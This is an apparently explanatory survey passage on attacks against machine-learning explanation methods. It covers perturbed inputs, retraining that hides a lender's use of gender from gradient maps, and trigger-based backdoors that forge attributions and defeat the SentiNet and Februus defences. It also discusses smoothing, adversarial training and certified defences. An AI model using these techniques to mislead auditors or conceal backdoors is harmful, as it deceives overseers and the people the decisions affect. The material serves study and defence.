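Such tests are possible because reference data for SHAP are supposed to resemble a specific population. Negative examples for TCAV could be tested similarly if the user stated a rule for drawing them, such as sampling uniformly from a named collection. Others could then compare the sample with the collection, but this would not reveal tampering with the collection itself.

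Auditors can also ask about related features. In preliminary tests on the income data, Laberge and colleagues tried to hide gender together with marital status and relationship, which partly reveal gender. The attack considerably reduced two of the three attributions, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek describe combining several explanation methods as a defence against altered images. This works when the adversary has targeted one method and the others are unaffected. It is less promising here because SHAP values and partial dependence plots computed from the same selected rows share the same bias, so at least one method would need data from another source.

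## Perturbing the input whose prediction is explained

An adversary who controls only the input being explained cannot change the model or the reference data. In most of these attacks, the altered input must also look unchanged to a person. The attacks work because many attribution methods compute slopes, and a function's slope can change a lot while its value barely changes.

### A ripple in the output

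Take a model with two features and the output

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100 x₂).

The second term adds or subtracts at most 0.01, but it oscillates so quickly that its slope, cos(100 x₂), ranges from −1 to 1.

| x₂ | Second term | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0157 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0314 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Changing x₂ from 0 to 0.0314 leaves the output the same but changes its gradient from 1 to −1. If x₂ is a colour value on a scale of 0 to 1, this change is almost exactly 8/255, the limit Brown and Kvinge set on changes to concept images.

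An attribution map that takes absolute values would hide this change of sign. The adversary can instead stop halfway, at 0.0157. This reduces x₂'s attribution from the same as x₁'s to zero, while changing the output by only 0.01.

Integrated gradients would resist this attack. With a baseline of 0, it gives x₂ the attribution 0.01 sin(100 x₂), which never exceeds 0.01. It resists the attack because the model adds the contributions of its two features separately. When features interact, changing one can alter the slopes of the others along the whole path from the baseline.

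### The curvature argument

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) explains the same effect in neural networks geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, which for two features is a line like a contour on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. An adversary can keep the output fixed by moving the input along the surface, and the gradient's direction changes quickly where the surface bends sharply.

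Let n(p) be the gradient at input p, scaled to length 1. For two inputs p and q on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q),

where d is the distance between the inputs along the surface and λ is the largest curvature nearby. A curvature of 100 means that the surface bends as tightly as a circle with a radius of 0.01.

The contours of the ripple model have a largest curvature of 100, and the path along one of them from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 0.0314 is about 0.038 long, so the bound is 3.8. The scaled gradient actually turns by 90 degrees, a change of 1.41. The bound holds but is useless here, because two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2. If the ripple were ten times slower, 0.01 sin(10 x₂), the largest curvature would be 1, and the same move could change the scaled gradient by at most about 0.03.

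Many image networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Their contours have straight pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. A softplus unit rounds off the kink:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)).

A large β makes softplus almost a ReLU, and a small β makes its bend gentler. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues show that λ is at most βC, where C depends on the weights, so lowering β tightens the bound. But they build C from products of the layers' weight norms, which can be very large in a deep network, so the theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a numerical guarantee.

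### Why images are easy to attack

Two years earlier, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had linked the problem to the number of features. When the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes.

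A simple vulnerable model computes q(w · x), where w is a list of weights and q is a curved function. If an adversary moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · x changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the weights are equal in size and w has Euclidean length 1, that sum is √d, where d is the number of features. With ε = 0.01, w · x therefore changes by 0.1 for 100 features and by 1 for 10,000.

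This model explains only part of the effect. Its gradient is always w multiplied by a single number, so the attack scales every attribution by the same factor. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map so that its entries sum to 1, which would cancel this change entirely. The adversary can move the highlight from one part of a picture to another only if the model has more than one such unit, by strengthening some and weakening others.

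In the simple model, the direction that most changes the explanation is also the one that most changes the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these directions can differ in a network with two layers, and they measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the directions are close to perpendicular, the adversary can change the explanation a lot with little effect on the prediction.

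### Attacks that keep the label

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. Ghorbani and colleagues tested their attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. The adversary took up to 300 gradient steps, changed no colour value by more than 8, and kept the most damaging version that the network still gave its original label. One attack reduced the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the importance map's centre of mass, and a third shifted importance to a chosen region. In one example of the third attack, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the maps highlighted a cloud above the truck.

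The targets were plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network by comparing activations with those for a reference input. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every colour value up or down by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that an attack is effective. But random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, while the centre-of-mass attack shifted the highlight to other parts of the picture.

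Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training examples that affected it most. They tested an attack with the same limit on 200 test images of roses and sunflowers. On average, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five after the attack.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and aimed for a complete map of the adversary's choice. Let h(x) be the map for the original image x, g(x) the network's outputs, x′ the altered image and hₜ the target map. The adversary minimises

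‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps all the outputs near their original values, including the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one. γ sets the balance between the two terms.

Gradient descent on this formula requires second derivatives, because the explanation is itself a gradient. In a ReLU network these are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the adversary can't use them to decide how to change the image. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus units while searching for the altered image, then tested that image on the original network.

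They attacked six attribution methods on a VGG-16 network, using 100 random ImageNet images for each method. Each target was the map of another random image, so a picture of a dog might receive the explanation for a cat. The forged maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. Attacks on the plain gradient gave comparable results on three other network architectures. One target map spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

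The formula has no term for the size of the change to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the changes afterwards and found them hardly perceptible. This is good evidence that such images exist, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed with a fixed limit on the size of the change.

### Changing the label and choosing the map

A conventional adversarial example can give itself away through its explanation, because the attribution map for the wrong label often looks odd. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that removes this warning. The adversary minimises

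prediction loss + λ × distance between the map and a target map,

with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The prediction loss is small when the network confidently gives the label the adversary wants.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues aimed to preserve the explanation, so the target map was the one for the unaltered image. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, two networks and four explanation methods: the plain gradient; CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM; MASK, which searches for the smallest part of the image whose removal lowers the class probability; and RTS, a second network that learns to draw maps directly.

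The attack produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases. To compare two maps, the researchers divided the area that both highlight by the area that either highlights. This overlap averaged more than 0.5 for every method and more than 0.9 for RTS. On a skin-lesion classifier with seven diagnoses, it exceeded 0.62 for all four methods. An overlap of 0.5 is a lenient standard for a close match, but the maps also looked the same to the researchers.

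They then ran a dual attack, which aimed to produce both a wrong label and an explanation map that highlighted a random patch unrelated to the object. The network gave the wrong label at least 99% of the time. The forged CAM maps were at a distance of 0.04 from the target map and 0.50 from the original. For the plain gradient, these distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so the forgery was much less complete.

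Zhang and colleagues partly explain this difference. The adversary needs gradients to change the label, so changing the label without changing the gradients is hard. For integrated gradients, they prove that the wrong class's probability can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute attributions along the path from the original image to the altered one.

This bound constrains the adversary only weakly. To raise the probability by 0.9, the attributions must add up to at least 0.9, but the adversary can spread that total over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, at about 0.00002 each. The bound also uses the original image as the baseline, whereas a user would normally use a black one.

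An image that fools one explanation method usually fails to fool another. The table gives the average distance between the maps for the original and altered images, so a lower number means the attack is better hidden. The last column shows results for an ordinary attack, designed without regard to explanations.

| Map compared | Attack on plain gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Ordinary attack |
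|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Most off-diagonal numbers are close to those in the last column. The attack on CAM is an exception, since it also brought the MASK and RTS maps closer to the originals than the ordinary attack did.

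### Attacks without the model's weights

The attacks so far need white-box access. An adversary who can only send queries can instead estimate slopes by comparing outputs for nearby inputs. In the ripple model, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.001 raises the output by 0.000998, which gives a slope of 0.998. But this difference disappears if the system rounds its outputs to two decimal places. Rounding can therefore hide the small variations in output that make an explanation easy to forge.

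An adversary who can also request explanations has an easier task, because they can try many small changes and keep those that move the explanation toward the one they want. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) tested a genetic algorithm of this kind against SHAP, and a black-box attack from 2020 against integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. It used four tabular cybersecurity datasets, covering phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent shopping sites.

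Both attacks mostly failed. In the example Mia and Pritom show for the genetic algorithm, the feature rankings before and after the attack had a correlation of 0.92, and in the other cases the correlation was between 0.95 and 1. The black-box attack succeeded on none of the 50 inputs they tried from each of three datasets and on 8% of those from the fourth. It took between 1.9 and 22 hours per dataset.

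The number of features probably accounts for much of this. The adversary could alter only numerical columns, and the shopping dataset had 3 of them and the malware dataset 28. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so far more tiny changes can add up. One of the models was also linear, and in a linear model a feature's SHAP value for a given set of reference data changes only when that feature's own value changes.

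The negative result has limits. The black-box attack had no published code, so Mia and Pritom wrote their own version. The attack's inventors had reported success on at least 97.5% of inputs from a different malware dataset. The genetic algorithm also ran for only 20 rounds on neural networks. Even so, the successful example shows an obstacle for any attack on tabular data, because it gave the length of a web address as a fraction, which a simple validity check would reject. In the same study, altering the model or the reference data worked far better than altering the explained input.

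Text poses a similar obstacle because an adversary can't change a word by a small amount, as they can change a pixel by 8/255. They have to use misspellings, changed punctuation or swapped words, which Baniecki and Biecek list as the usual perturbations for text. The adversary can try substitutes for each word in turn and keep any that preserve the label and change the ranking of the remaining words. With 20 words and 10 substitutes for each, one pass takes 200 trials. The reader can see every substitution, so the new sentence has to seem natural. Substitutions also make it harder to measure how much the explanation has changed, because the new word is a different feature from the one it replaced.

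Noppel combines input perturbation with tampering during training. A trigger planted in the training data controls the label, and a separate perturbation of each image controls its explanation, so the adversary can tailor the explanation to each image.

### Altering the class images in TCAV

For TCAV, the explained input is a set of class images, and because its score is a share of those images, each one has a limited effect on it. If the set has 200 images, and both the CAV and the membership of the set are fixed, each image adds either 0 or 1/200 to the score. An adversary who alters 10 images can therefore change the score by at most 10/200 = 0.05.

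If the true score is 0.8 over 200 images, 160 of them have a positive S(x). To bring the score below 0.5, the adversary has to reverse the sign for at least 61 of those. Altering the concept's positive examples is far more efficient, because it changes the CAV and therefore S(x) for all 200 images.

A shift of 0.05 can still matter for a concept near the threshold. If the true mean score over repeated runs is 0.52, the adversary may be able to lower it to 0.47. The usual significance test would not detect the change, since every run uses the same altered class images. With enough consistent runs, the user would conclude that the concept has a small but significant negative influence.

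The magnitude score has no such limit. If the adversary can lower S(x) by 20 for each of 10 images, the mean over 200 images falls by 1. How far S(x) can move depends on how sharply the model's gradients change near those images.

The limit of 0.05 also does not hold if the adversary can change which images are in the set. Some users include only images that the model assigns to the class. If the adversary made the model mislabel 10 images with a positive S(x), the score would change from 160/200 to 150/190, or 0.79. Adding 10 images with a negative S(x) would change it to 160/210, or 0.76. These changes are small, but someone who can add images without limit can move the score as far as they like. Concept bottleneck models are more vulnerable to a single altered image, because they predict concepts for each input separately.

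In the test where TCAV scores set two altered images apart from real zebras, Kim and colleagues' adversary was trying only to change the label. An adversary who knew about the check could add a term to the objective, such as

prediction loss + λ(S(x) − s)²,

where s is a typical value for real zebras. To pass a comparison over many CAVs, they would need one such term for each CAV or for a representative sample.

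An attacker who knows how a detector works can be much harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that smooths a picture slightly and raises an alarm if the network's prediction changes. It caught about 99% of the images from their original attacks on MASK and RTS. After they added the smoothing step to the adversary's objective, it caught only 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS.

### Smoothing and averaging

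SmoothGrad, an established way to reduce noise in maps, adds random noise to copies of the input and averages their explanations. In the ripple model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the average gradient for x₂ to about 1% of its former range, while the gradient for x₁ stays at 1. The attack that changed the x₂ gradient from 1 to −1 now has almost no effect, since the average is 0.011 at x₂ = 0 and −0.011 at x₂ = 0.0314.

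Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, a faster alternative to SmoothGrad. The user keeps the original model unchanged but computes the explanation from a copy with softplus units and a β of around 1. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs a pass for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. For a single-layer network, the two methods are equivalent if SmoothGrad's noise has the right distribution.

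Both methods largely restored the original maps when the adversary attacked the unsmoothed explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues also ran 100 attacks per method in which the adversary knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed explanation. The forged maps resembled their targets less than before, and the changes to the images were as large or larger. This is better evidence that smoothing works than a test against an unaware adversary, although the same team designed both the defence and the attack.

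Smoothing also changes what the explanation describes. The smoothed gradient in the ripple model summarises behaviour over a small neighbourhood well, but it hides a real sensitivity at the exact input. With β-smoothing, the map describes a modified network rather than the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that gradient maps came to resemble those of other attribution methods as β fell, so the choice of β affects the explanation even without an attack.

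Averaging the maps from several explanation methods works as a defense only if an attack on one method has little effect on the others. If an adversary completely replaces one of three maps, the other two still make up two-thirds of the average. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an example in which an attack on guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, succeeded, but the average of several methods' maps changed much less. The adversary in that example targeted only one method and did not take the averaging into account.

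Zhang and colleagues also suggest combining methods, but point out, without testing it, that an adversary could include all of them in the objective. Since Dombrowski and colleagues used the same formula to forge explanations from six methods one at a time, adding up the terms is an obvious next step. It is an open question whether one altered image could forge all six explanations within a tight limit on the alteration. Explanations from different methods also differ when there is no attack, so a user can't treat every difference as evidence of one.

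### Training the model or the explainer

Another option is to train a model with fewer sharp bends. Ghorbani and colleagues recommend training methods that constrain a network's non-linearity, and Dombrowski and colleagues leave changes to training for future work. One way to reduce the bends is to add a curvature penalty to the training objective, a term that grows with the second derivatives.

In the ripple model, the second derivative in x₂ is −100 sin(100 x₂), whose square averages 5,000. Removing the ripple would eliminate the penalty and change the output by at most 0.01. Unlike β-smoothing, the penalty changes the model that makes the predictions, so the explanation still describes the deployed model. A real network may need some sharp curvature to separate similar classes, and penalizing it would then reduce accuracy. An adaptive test would have to attack the finished network and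 let the adversary choose new perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained the explainer, RTS, on their own attack, rewarding it for producing different maps for the original and altered images. Afterwards, the attack could no longer reproduce the original maps, while the maps for unaltered images stayed almost the same. They tested RTS with the same kind of attack they had used in training.

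This defence works only for explainers that learn from data, so it can't be applied to plain gradients, which involve no training. It also makes explanations more sensitive, while smoothing makes them less sensitive. This is the conflict between notions of robustness described earlier.

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Noppel extends this to attacks on explanations and compares the result with earlier methods for stabilising them. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the labels, was very effective against perturbations aimed at explanations and outperformed the dedicated defences. The protection also carried over across five types of attack and different target maps, so a developer doesn't have to guess exactly what the adversary wants.

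The ripple model gives no reason to expect this success. A ripple of 0.01 hardly affects the label, so training on labels alone would probably do little to remove it. In real networks, the two kinds of sensitivity seem to be more closely linked. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute both in part to the large number of features.

All the existing defenses lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 5 to 22 percentage points. A classifier that was right 90% of the time would then be right 68% to 85% of the time, which few developers would accept merely to protect its explanations. Training also takes longer, because the developer has to compute new attacks throughout.

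### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given limit can alter an explanation by more than a stated amount. It holds even against an adversary who knows the defence. The region of constant gradient around an input, mentioned earlier for piecewise linear networks, gives one kind of certificate, but an adversary may be able to move the input outside that region.

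Averaging over noise gives another. Suppose that a feature's gradient always lies between −1 and 1 and that the user averages it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the adversary moves the input by a total distance r, the average can change by at most

2 × (2Φ(r/2σ) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If r is a tenth of σ, the limit is about 0.08. This holds for any model whose gradient stays in that range, though a user who averages a finite number of noisy copies has to allow for sampling error.

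Images are difficult because small changes to many colour values add up to a large total distance. An adversary who changes each of 150,528 colour values by 8/255 moves the image by about 12.2. Keeping the limit at 0.08 would then require a σ of about 122, where colours range from 0 to 1, and that much noise would completely obscure the picture. With a more reasonable σ of 0.2, the same guarantee covers a total distance of 0.02, enough to change a single colour value by 5/255.

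## Retraining a model so that its explanations mislead

Someone who trains, hosts or passes on a model can change its weights once and mislead everyone who later asks for an explanation, whereas an adversary who perturbs inputs has to start again for each new input. The altered model must stay accurate, or the victim will reject it. The attacker can change many explanations without reducing accuracy because accuracy depends only on the model's outputs for real data, while those explanations also depend on how the outputs would change if an input moved away from real data.

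### Slopes that the data leave open

Suppose that a dataset has two features and that x₂ is 0 in every row. The two models

3x₁ and 3x₁ + 100x₂

give the same output for every row, so no test on such data can tell them apart. Their gradients are (3, 0) and (3, 100). The plain gradient gives x₁ all the credit in the first model and only 3% of it in the second.

Both gradients are correct. The second model's output would change a lot if x₂ changed, but x₂ is constant in the data, so it doesn't influence any actual prediction. That model's gradient misleads a user who wants to know what drives those predictions.

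Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which would hide the extra term here because 100 × 0 = 0. But if x₂ is 1 in every row, the adversary can use 3x₁ + 100(x₂ − 1), and x₂ gets an attribution of 100. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also gives x₂ an attribution of 100, because the line from the baseline to the input passes through points that never occur in the data. With a baseline of (0, 1), the attribution would be 0.

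Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that real data fill only a thin, possibly curved sheet in the space of all possible inputs. This is plausible for photographs, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Let D be the number of input features and d the number of dimensions of the sheet, which mathematicians call the data manifold. For any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the sheet and whose gradient differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most

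d/D.

The outputs on the sheet determine the slopes in the d directions along it. The adversary can set the other D − d slopes to match the target exactly. After rescaling, each of the d fixed slopes adds at most 1 to the squared error, so the average over all D features is at most d/D. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If such pictures filled a sheet of 50 dimensions, a number invented for illustration, the error would be at most about 0.016.

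The theorem shows that the second classifier exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training will produce it. It also requires the data to lie exactly on the sheet. In the two-feature example, the second model's output would shift by 1 for a row with x₂ = 0.01.

The same reasoning may explain why the plain gradients of honestly trained networks look noisy. According to Anders and colleagues, training doesn't determine the slopes in directions that lead away from the data, so those slopes are essentially random.

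### A lender that hides its use of gender

Anders and colleagues illustrate the attack with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the plain gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is therefore 0 for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision.

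| Feature | Original weight | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0 | −1,000 |

Gender now looks negligible beside the two financial features, although it affects each decision as much as before. This manipulation is easy to detect, since anyone who reads the weights will wonder why income and tax almost cancel. An auditor could also expose it by entering a made-up applicant whose tax is too high by 0.01, which lowers the score before the final sigmoid by 10. The same manipulation is much harder to detect in a deep network because no single weight has to stand out.

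### Adding an explanation term to the training objective

For neural networks, the adversary usually can't write down the second classifier directly and has to train it. Anders and colleagues start from the original model and minimise

(difference between old and new outputs)² + γ × (difference between new explanation and target)²,

summed over the training data. Their target was a map in the shape of the number 42. On three small image datasets, the forged maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained network fooled the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and the forgery also worked on test images.

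Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had earlier used a looser objective on full-size ImageNet photographs. They minimised

classification loss + λ × explanation penalty.

The first term keeps the network accurate but allows it to make different mistakes from the original, so their constraint is closer to ε-accuracy than to ε-agreement. They retrained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with several penalties. One pushed the maps to highlight the frame of the picture, regardless of what the picture shows. Another lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and a third moved each map's centre of mass.

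The next table gives results for the frame attack on 10,000 validation images. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Heo and colleagues computed the maps for LRP and the plain gradient at a late layer.

| Network and method attacked | Grad-CAM maps fooled | LRP maps fooled | Gradient maps fooled | Accuracy before and after |
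|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% | 72.4%, 71.8% |
| VGG19, Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 72.4%, 71.5% |
| ResNet50, LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% | 76.1%, 73.0% |
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 76.1%, 74.2% |
| DenseNet121, LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% | 74.4%, 72.5% |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% | 74.4%, 73.7% |

The attack on LRP also fooled the plain gradient in all three networks, while the attack on Grad-CAM almost never fooled LRP. An auditor who compared Grad-CAM with LRP would therefore have seen the two explanations conflict in most cases. The percentages depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose, so they are more useful for comparing attacks than as absolute rates.

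In a more ambitious attack, Heo and colleagues swapped the explanations of two classes. They tested it on 200 composite images, each containing an elephant and a fire engine. When the attack targeted LRP, about 95% of the swaps succeeded on VGG19, roughly a third on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121.

To check whether the retrained networks had actually begun to rely on the frame, Heo and colleagues tested the DenseNet121 model whose top-ranked Grad-CAM pixels they had suppressed. They altered pixels in order of importance and measured how the prediction deteriorated. When they used the order from the original explanations, the old and new networks deteriorated almost identically, which suggests that both relied on the same parts of the picture. When they used the order from the forged explanations, the prediction held up better than when they altered pixels at random.

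This is good evidence that the forged maps were wrong, and the test doesn't require the original model. An auditor can alter the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and compare the effect with that of altering pixels in a random order. A more careful adversary could aim for maps that beat a random order but still omit one feature the adversary wants to hide. Altered pictures also look unnatural, so a query detector wrapped around the model could recognize them and change the output.

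### Hiding reliance on a sensitive feature

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, wanted one particular feature, such as gender or race, to look unimportant. Their objective is

L + (α/n) × Σ |∂L/∂xⱼ|,

where L is the ordinary classification loss, xⱼ is the sensitive feature and the sum runs over all n training examples. The second term penalises any slope of the loss in that feature. They set α to 3 and retrained for 100 steps.

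A feature with only two values shows how a model could satisfy this penalty and still use the feature. Let the output be

s(x) = 3x² − 2x³,

with x = 0 for women and x = 1 for men. The output is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man, so gender decides everything. But the slope, 6x − 6x², is 0 at both values, and the plain gradient gives gender no credit.

Dimanov and colleagues tested the attack on data about incomes, German credit applicants, bank customers and criminal defendants, using networks with up to nine hidden layers. In the income data, they ranked features by importance, with larger numbers meaning less important. Across all six explanation methods they tried, which included integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, the average rank of gender was between 3.9 and 6.6 before the attack and between 10.6 and 12.6 afterwards. The attack also worked on test data.

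The success against LIME and SHAP is hard to interpret because neither method relies on slopes at the data points. In the example of s(x), both would detect that changing 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. If they also rank gender low, the retrained model may really depend on it less.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that the retrained models still used the sensitive features. These models were more accurate than models trained with the sensitive feature held constant, so the feature seems to have contributed to their accuracy. Partial dependence plots also showed that the output could still vary with the feature. Neither result rules out that the models relied on it less than before. By standard measures of fairness, some models became fairer and others less fair. This supports the narrower conclusion that a low importance score for a sensitive feature doesn't show that a model is fair.

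A model that ignores the sensitive feature can still be unfair, because it can use other features that correlate with the sensitive one. In that case, an explanation that gives the sensitive feature no importance is correct, but it is a mistake to treat it as a test of fairness.

The retrained models lost between 2 and 6 percentage points of test accuracy on average, depending on the dataset and feature. They also gave different predictions from the originals for 7% to 19% of test cases. A regulator would notice these changes only by comparing the retrained model with the original.

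### Explanation-aware backdoors

The retrained models described so far give misleading explanations for all inputs, so anyone who examines a few explanations may become suspicious. A backdoored model gives ordinary explanations unless the adversary has added a trigger to the input. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) presented such attacks with several goals, and Noppel reports extensive experiments with them in his thesis.

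Adding a trigger also takes much less time than tailoring a perturbation to each input. Noppel needed about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card to perturb ten images and forge their explanations, while pasting a small patch on them takes almost no time.

The adversary fine-tunes a trained network on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs, minimising

(1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × distance between the explanation and the intended one.

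For a clean input, the intended explanation is the one that the original model gave. For a triggered input, it depends on the goal:

- In a prediction-preserving attack, the adversary picks a fixed map and leaves the label alone.
- In a dual attack, the adversary also relabels the triggered training inputs as a chosen class.
- In an explanation-preserving attack, the adversary changes the label but asks for the original model's explanation of the same input without the trigger. The trigger then determines the prediction without showing up in the map.

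As in Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks on single images, Noppel trained with softplus units and put the ReLUs back for testing.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet20 network that was originally 91.9% accurate. In the experiments below, the trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel patch covering 1.6% of the image, and the first two attacks aimed to produce a square-shaped map. Relevance-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but weights its maps by relevance propagation. The fourth column gives accuracy for the prediction-preserving attack and, for the other two, the share of images containing the trigger that received the adversary's label.

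| Goal | Explanation method | Accuracy on clean images | Result with trigger | Distance from intended map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Plain gradient | 91.7% | 81.6% accurate | 0.12 |
| Prediction-preserving | Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 89.3% accurate | 0.04 |
| Prediction-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 88.8% accurate | 0.06 |
| Dual | Plain gradient | 91.7% | 100% mislabelled | 0.03 |
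| Dual | Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 100% mislabelled | 0.03 |
| Dual | Relevance-CAM | 91.7% | 100% mislabelled | 0.03 |
| Explanation-preserving | Plain gradient | 91.6% | 100% mislabelled | 0.61 |
| Explanation-preserving | Grad-CAM | 91.3% | 99.9% mislabelled | 0.11 |
| Explanation-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 99.8% mislabelled | 0.12 |

When an attack failed to transfer between the plain gradient and another method, in either direction, the distances were 1.5 to 2.3. Most of the numbers in the last column are small by comparison. The plain gradient was the hardest method to control. In the prediction-preserving attack, its maps for clean images also moved away from the original model's, by 0.60 on average, which a defender who had kept some of the original maps might notice.

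A single network can learn several triggers. Noppel trained a network to respond to a square, triangle, circle or cross in the corner of the picture with an explanation map showing the same shape. In another version of the dual attack, the trigger inverted the map, so that the least important regions looked the most important. This worked well for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM but not reliably for the plain gradient.

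Baniecki and Biecek describe an earlier design by Viering and colleagues in which the altered network gives false Grad-CAM maps by default and a trigger restores the original ones. An operator could use this to keep correct explanations for itself while showing false ones to everyone else.

### Backdoors against defences that use explanations

Some defences against ordinary backdoors rely on attribution maps. If a small patch determines the prediction, Grad-CAM should highlight the patch. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region, pastes it onto clean pictures and checks whether the model's predictions for them change. Februus removes the highlighted region and fills the gap using a generative network.

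Noppel tested the explanation-preserving attack against both defenses. With an ordinary backdoor, the region that SentiNet cut out overlapped with the trigger by 62% to 74%, depending on the threshold. With the explanation-preserving backdoor, the overlap was 1% or less. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements could tell triggered from clean images almost perfectly for the ordinary backdoor, but was right only 56% to 65% of the time for the explanation-preserving one, where guessing would give 50%.

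Februus reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the new backdoor still succeeded 99.9% of the time. As well as misleading people, the false explanations disabled a defence that would have protected the predictions. Noppel expects methods that clean inputs without using explanations to remain effective, though this still needs testing.

### An Android malware detector

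Noppel also attacked a detector of malicious Android apps, a network with two hidden layers that uses features such as requested permissions and the web addresses in an app's code. The data contained 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. An analyst would see the ten features that the plain gradient ranks highest.

The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which malware authors can add to an app without changing what it does. Noppel trained the detector to classify any app with this trigger as harmless, and trained it so that the explanation would show the ten most common features of harmless apps. The detector classified all malware with the trigger as harmless, and the ten features shown matched the target list almost exactly.

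On apps without the trigger, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed, from 0.679 to 0.672. But the share of malware it caught rose from 70% to 81%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 66% to 57%. An operator who monitored false alarms might notice the change, though the values varied considerably over ten repetitions. For clean apps, about nine of the explanation's top ten features stayed the same on average.

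This case is more realistic than square-shaped maps on small photographs because the forged reasons look like ones an analyst might expect. The apps date from 2014 to 2016, and Noppel does not present the detector as state of the art.

### Manipulated feature visualizations

Feature visualization, which searches for an image that strongly activates a neuron, gives an adversary even more freedom, because the search usually starts from noise and passes mostly through images unlike any photograph. An adversary can retrain the model to change the neuron's response to those images while preserving its response to real photographs.

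Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, built small circuits that make a network's feature visualizations misleading. Such a circuit passes on one signal for natural images and another for the synthetic images that arise during visualization, so the user sees a pattern unrelated to the neuron's normal role. They also found that untampered networks process visualizations very differently from natural images, which casts doubt on the method even without an adversary.

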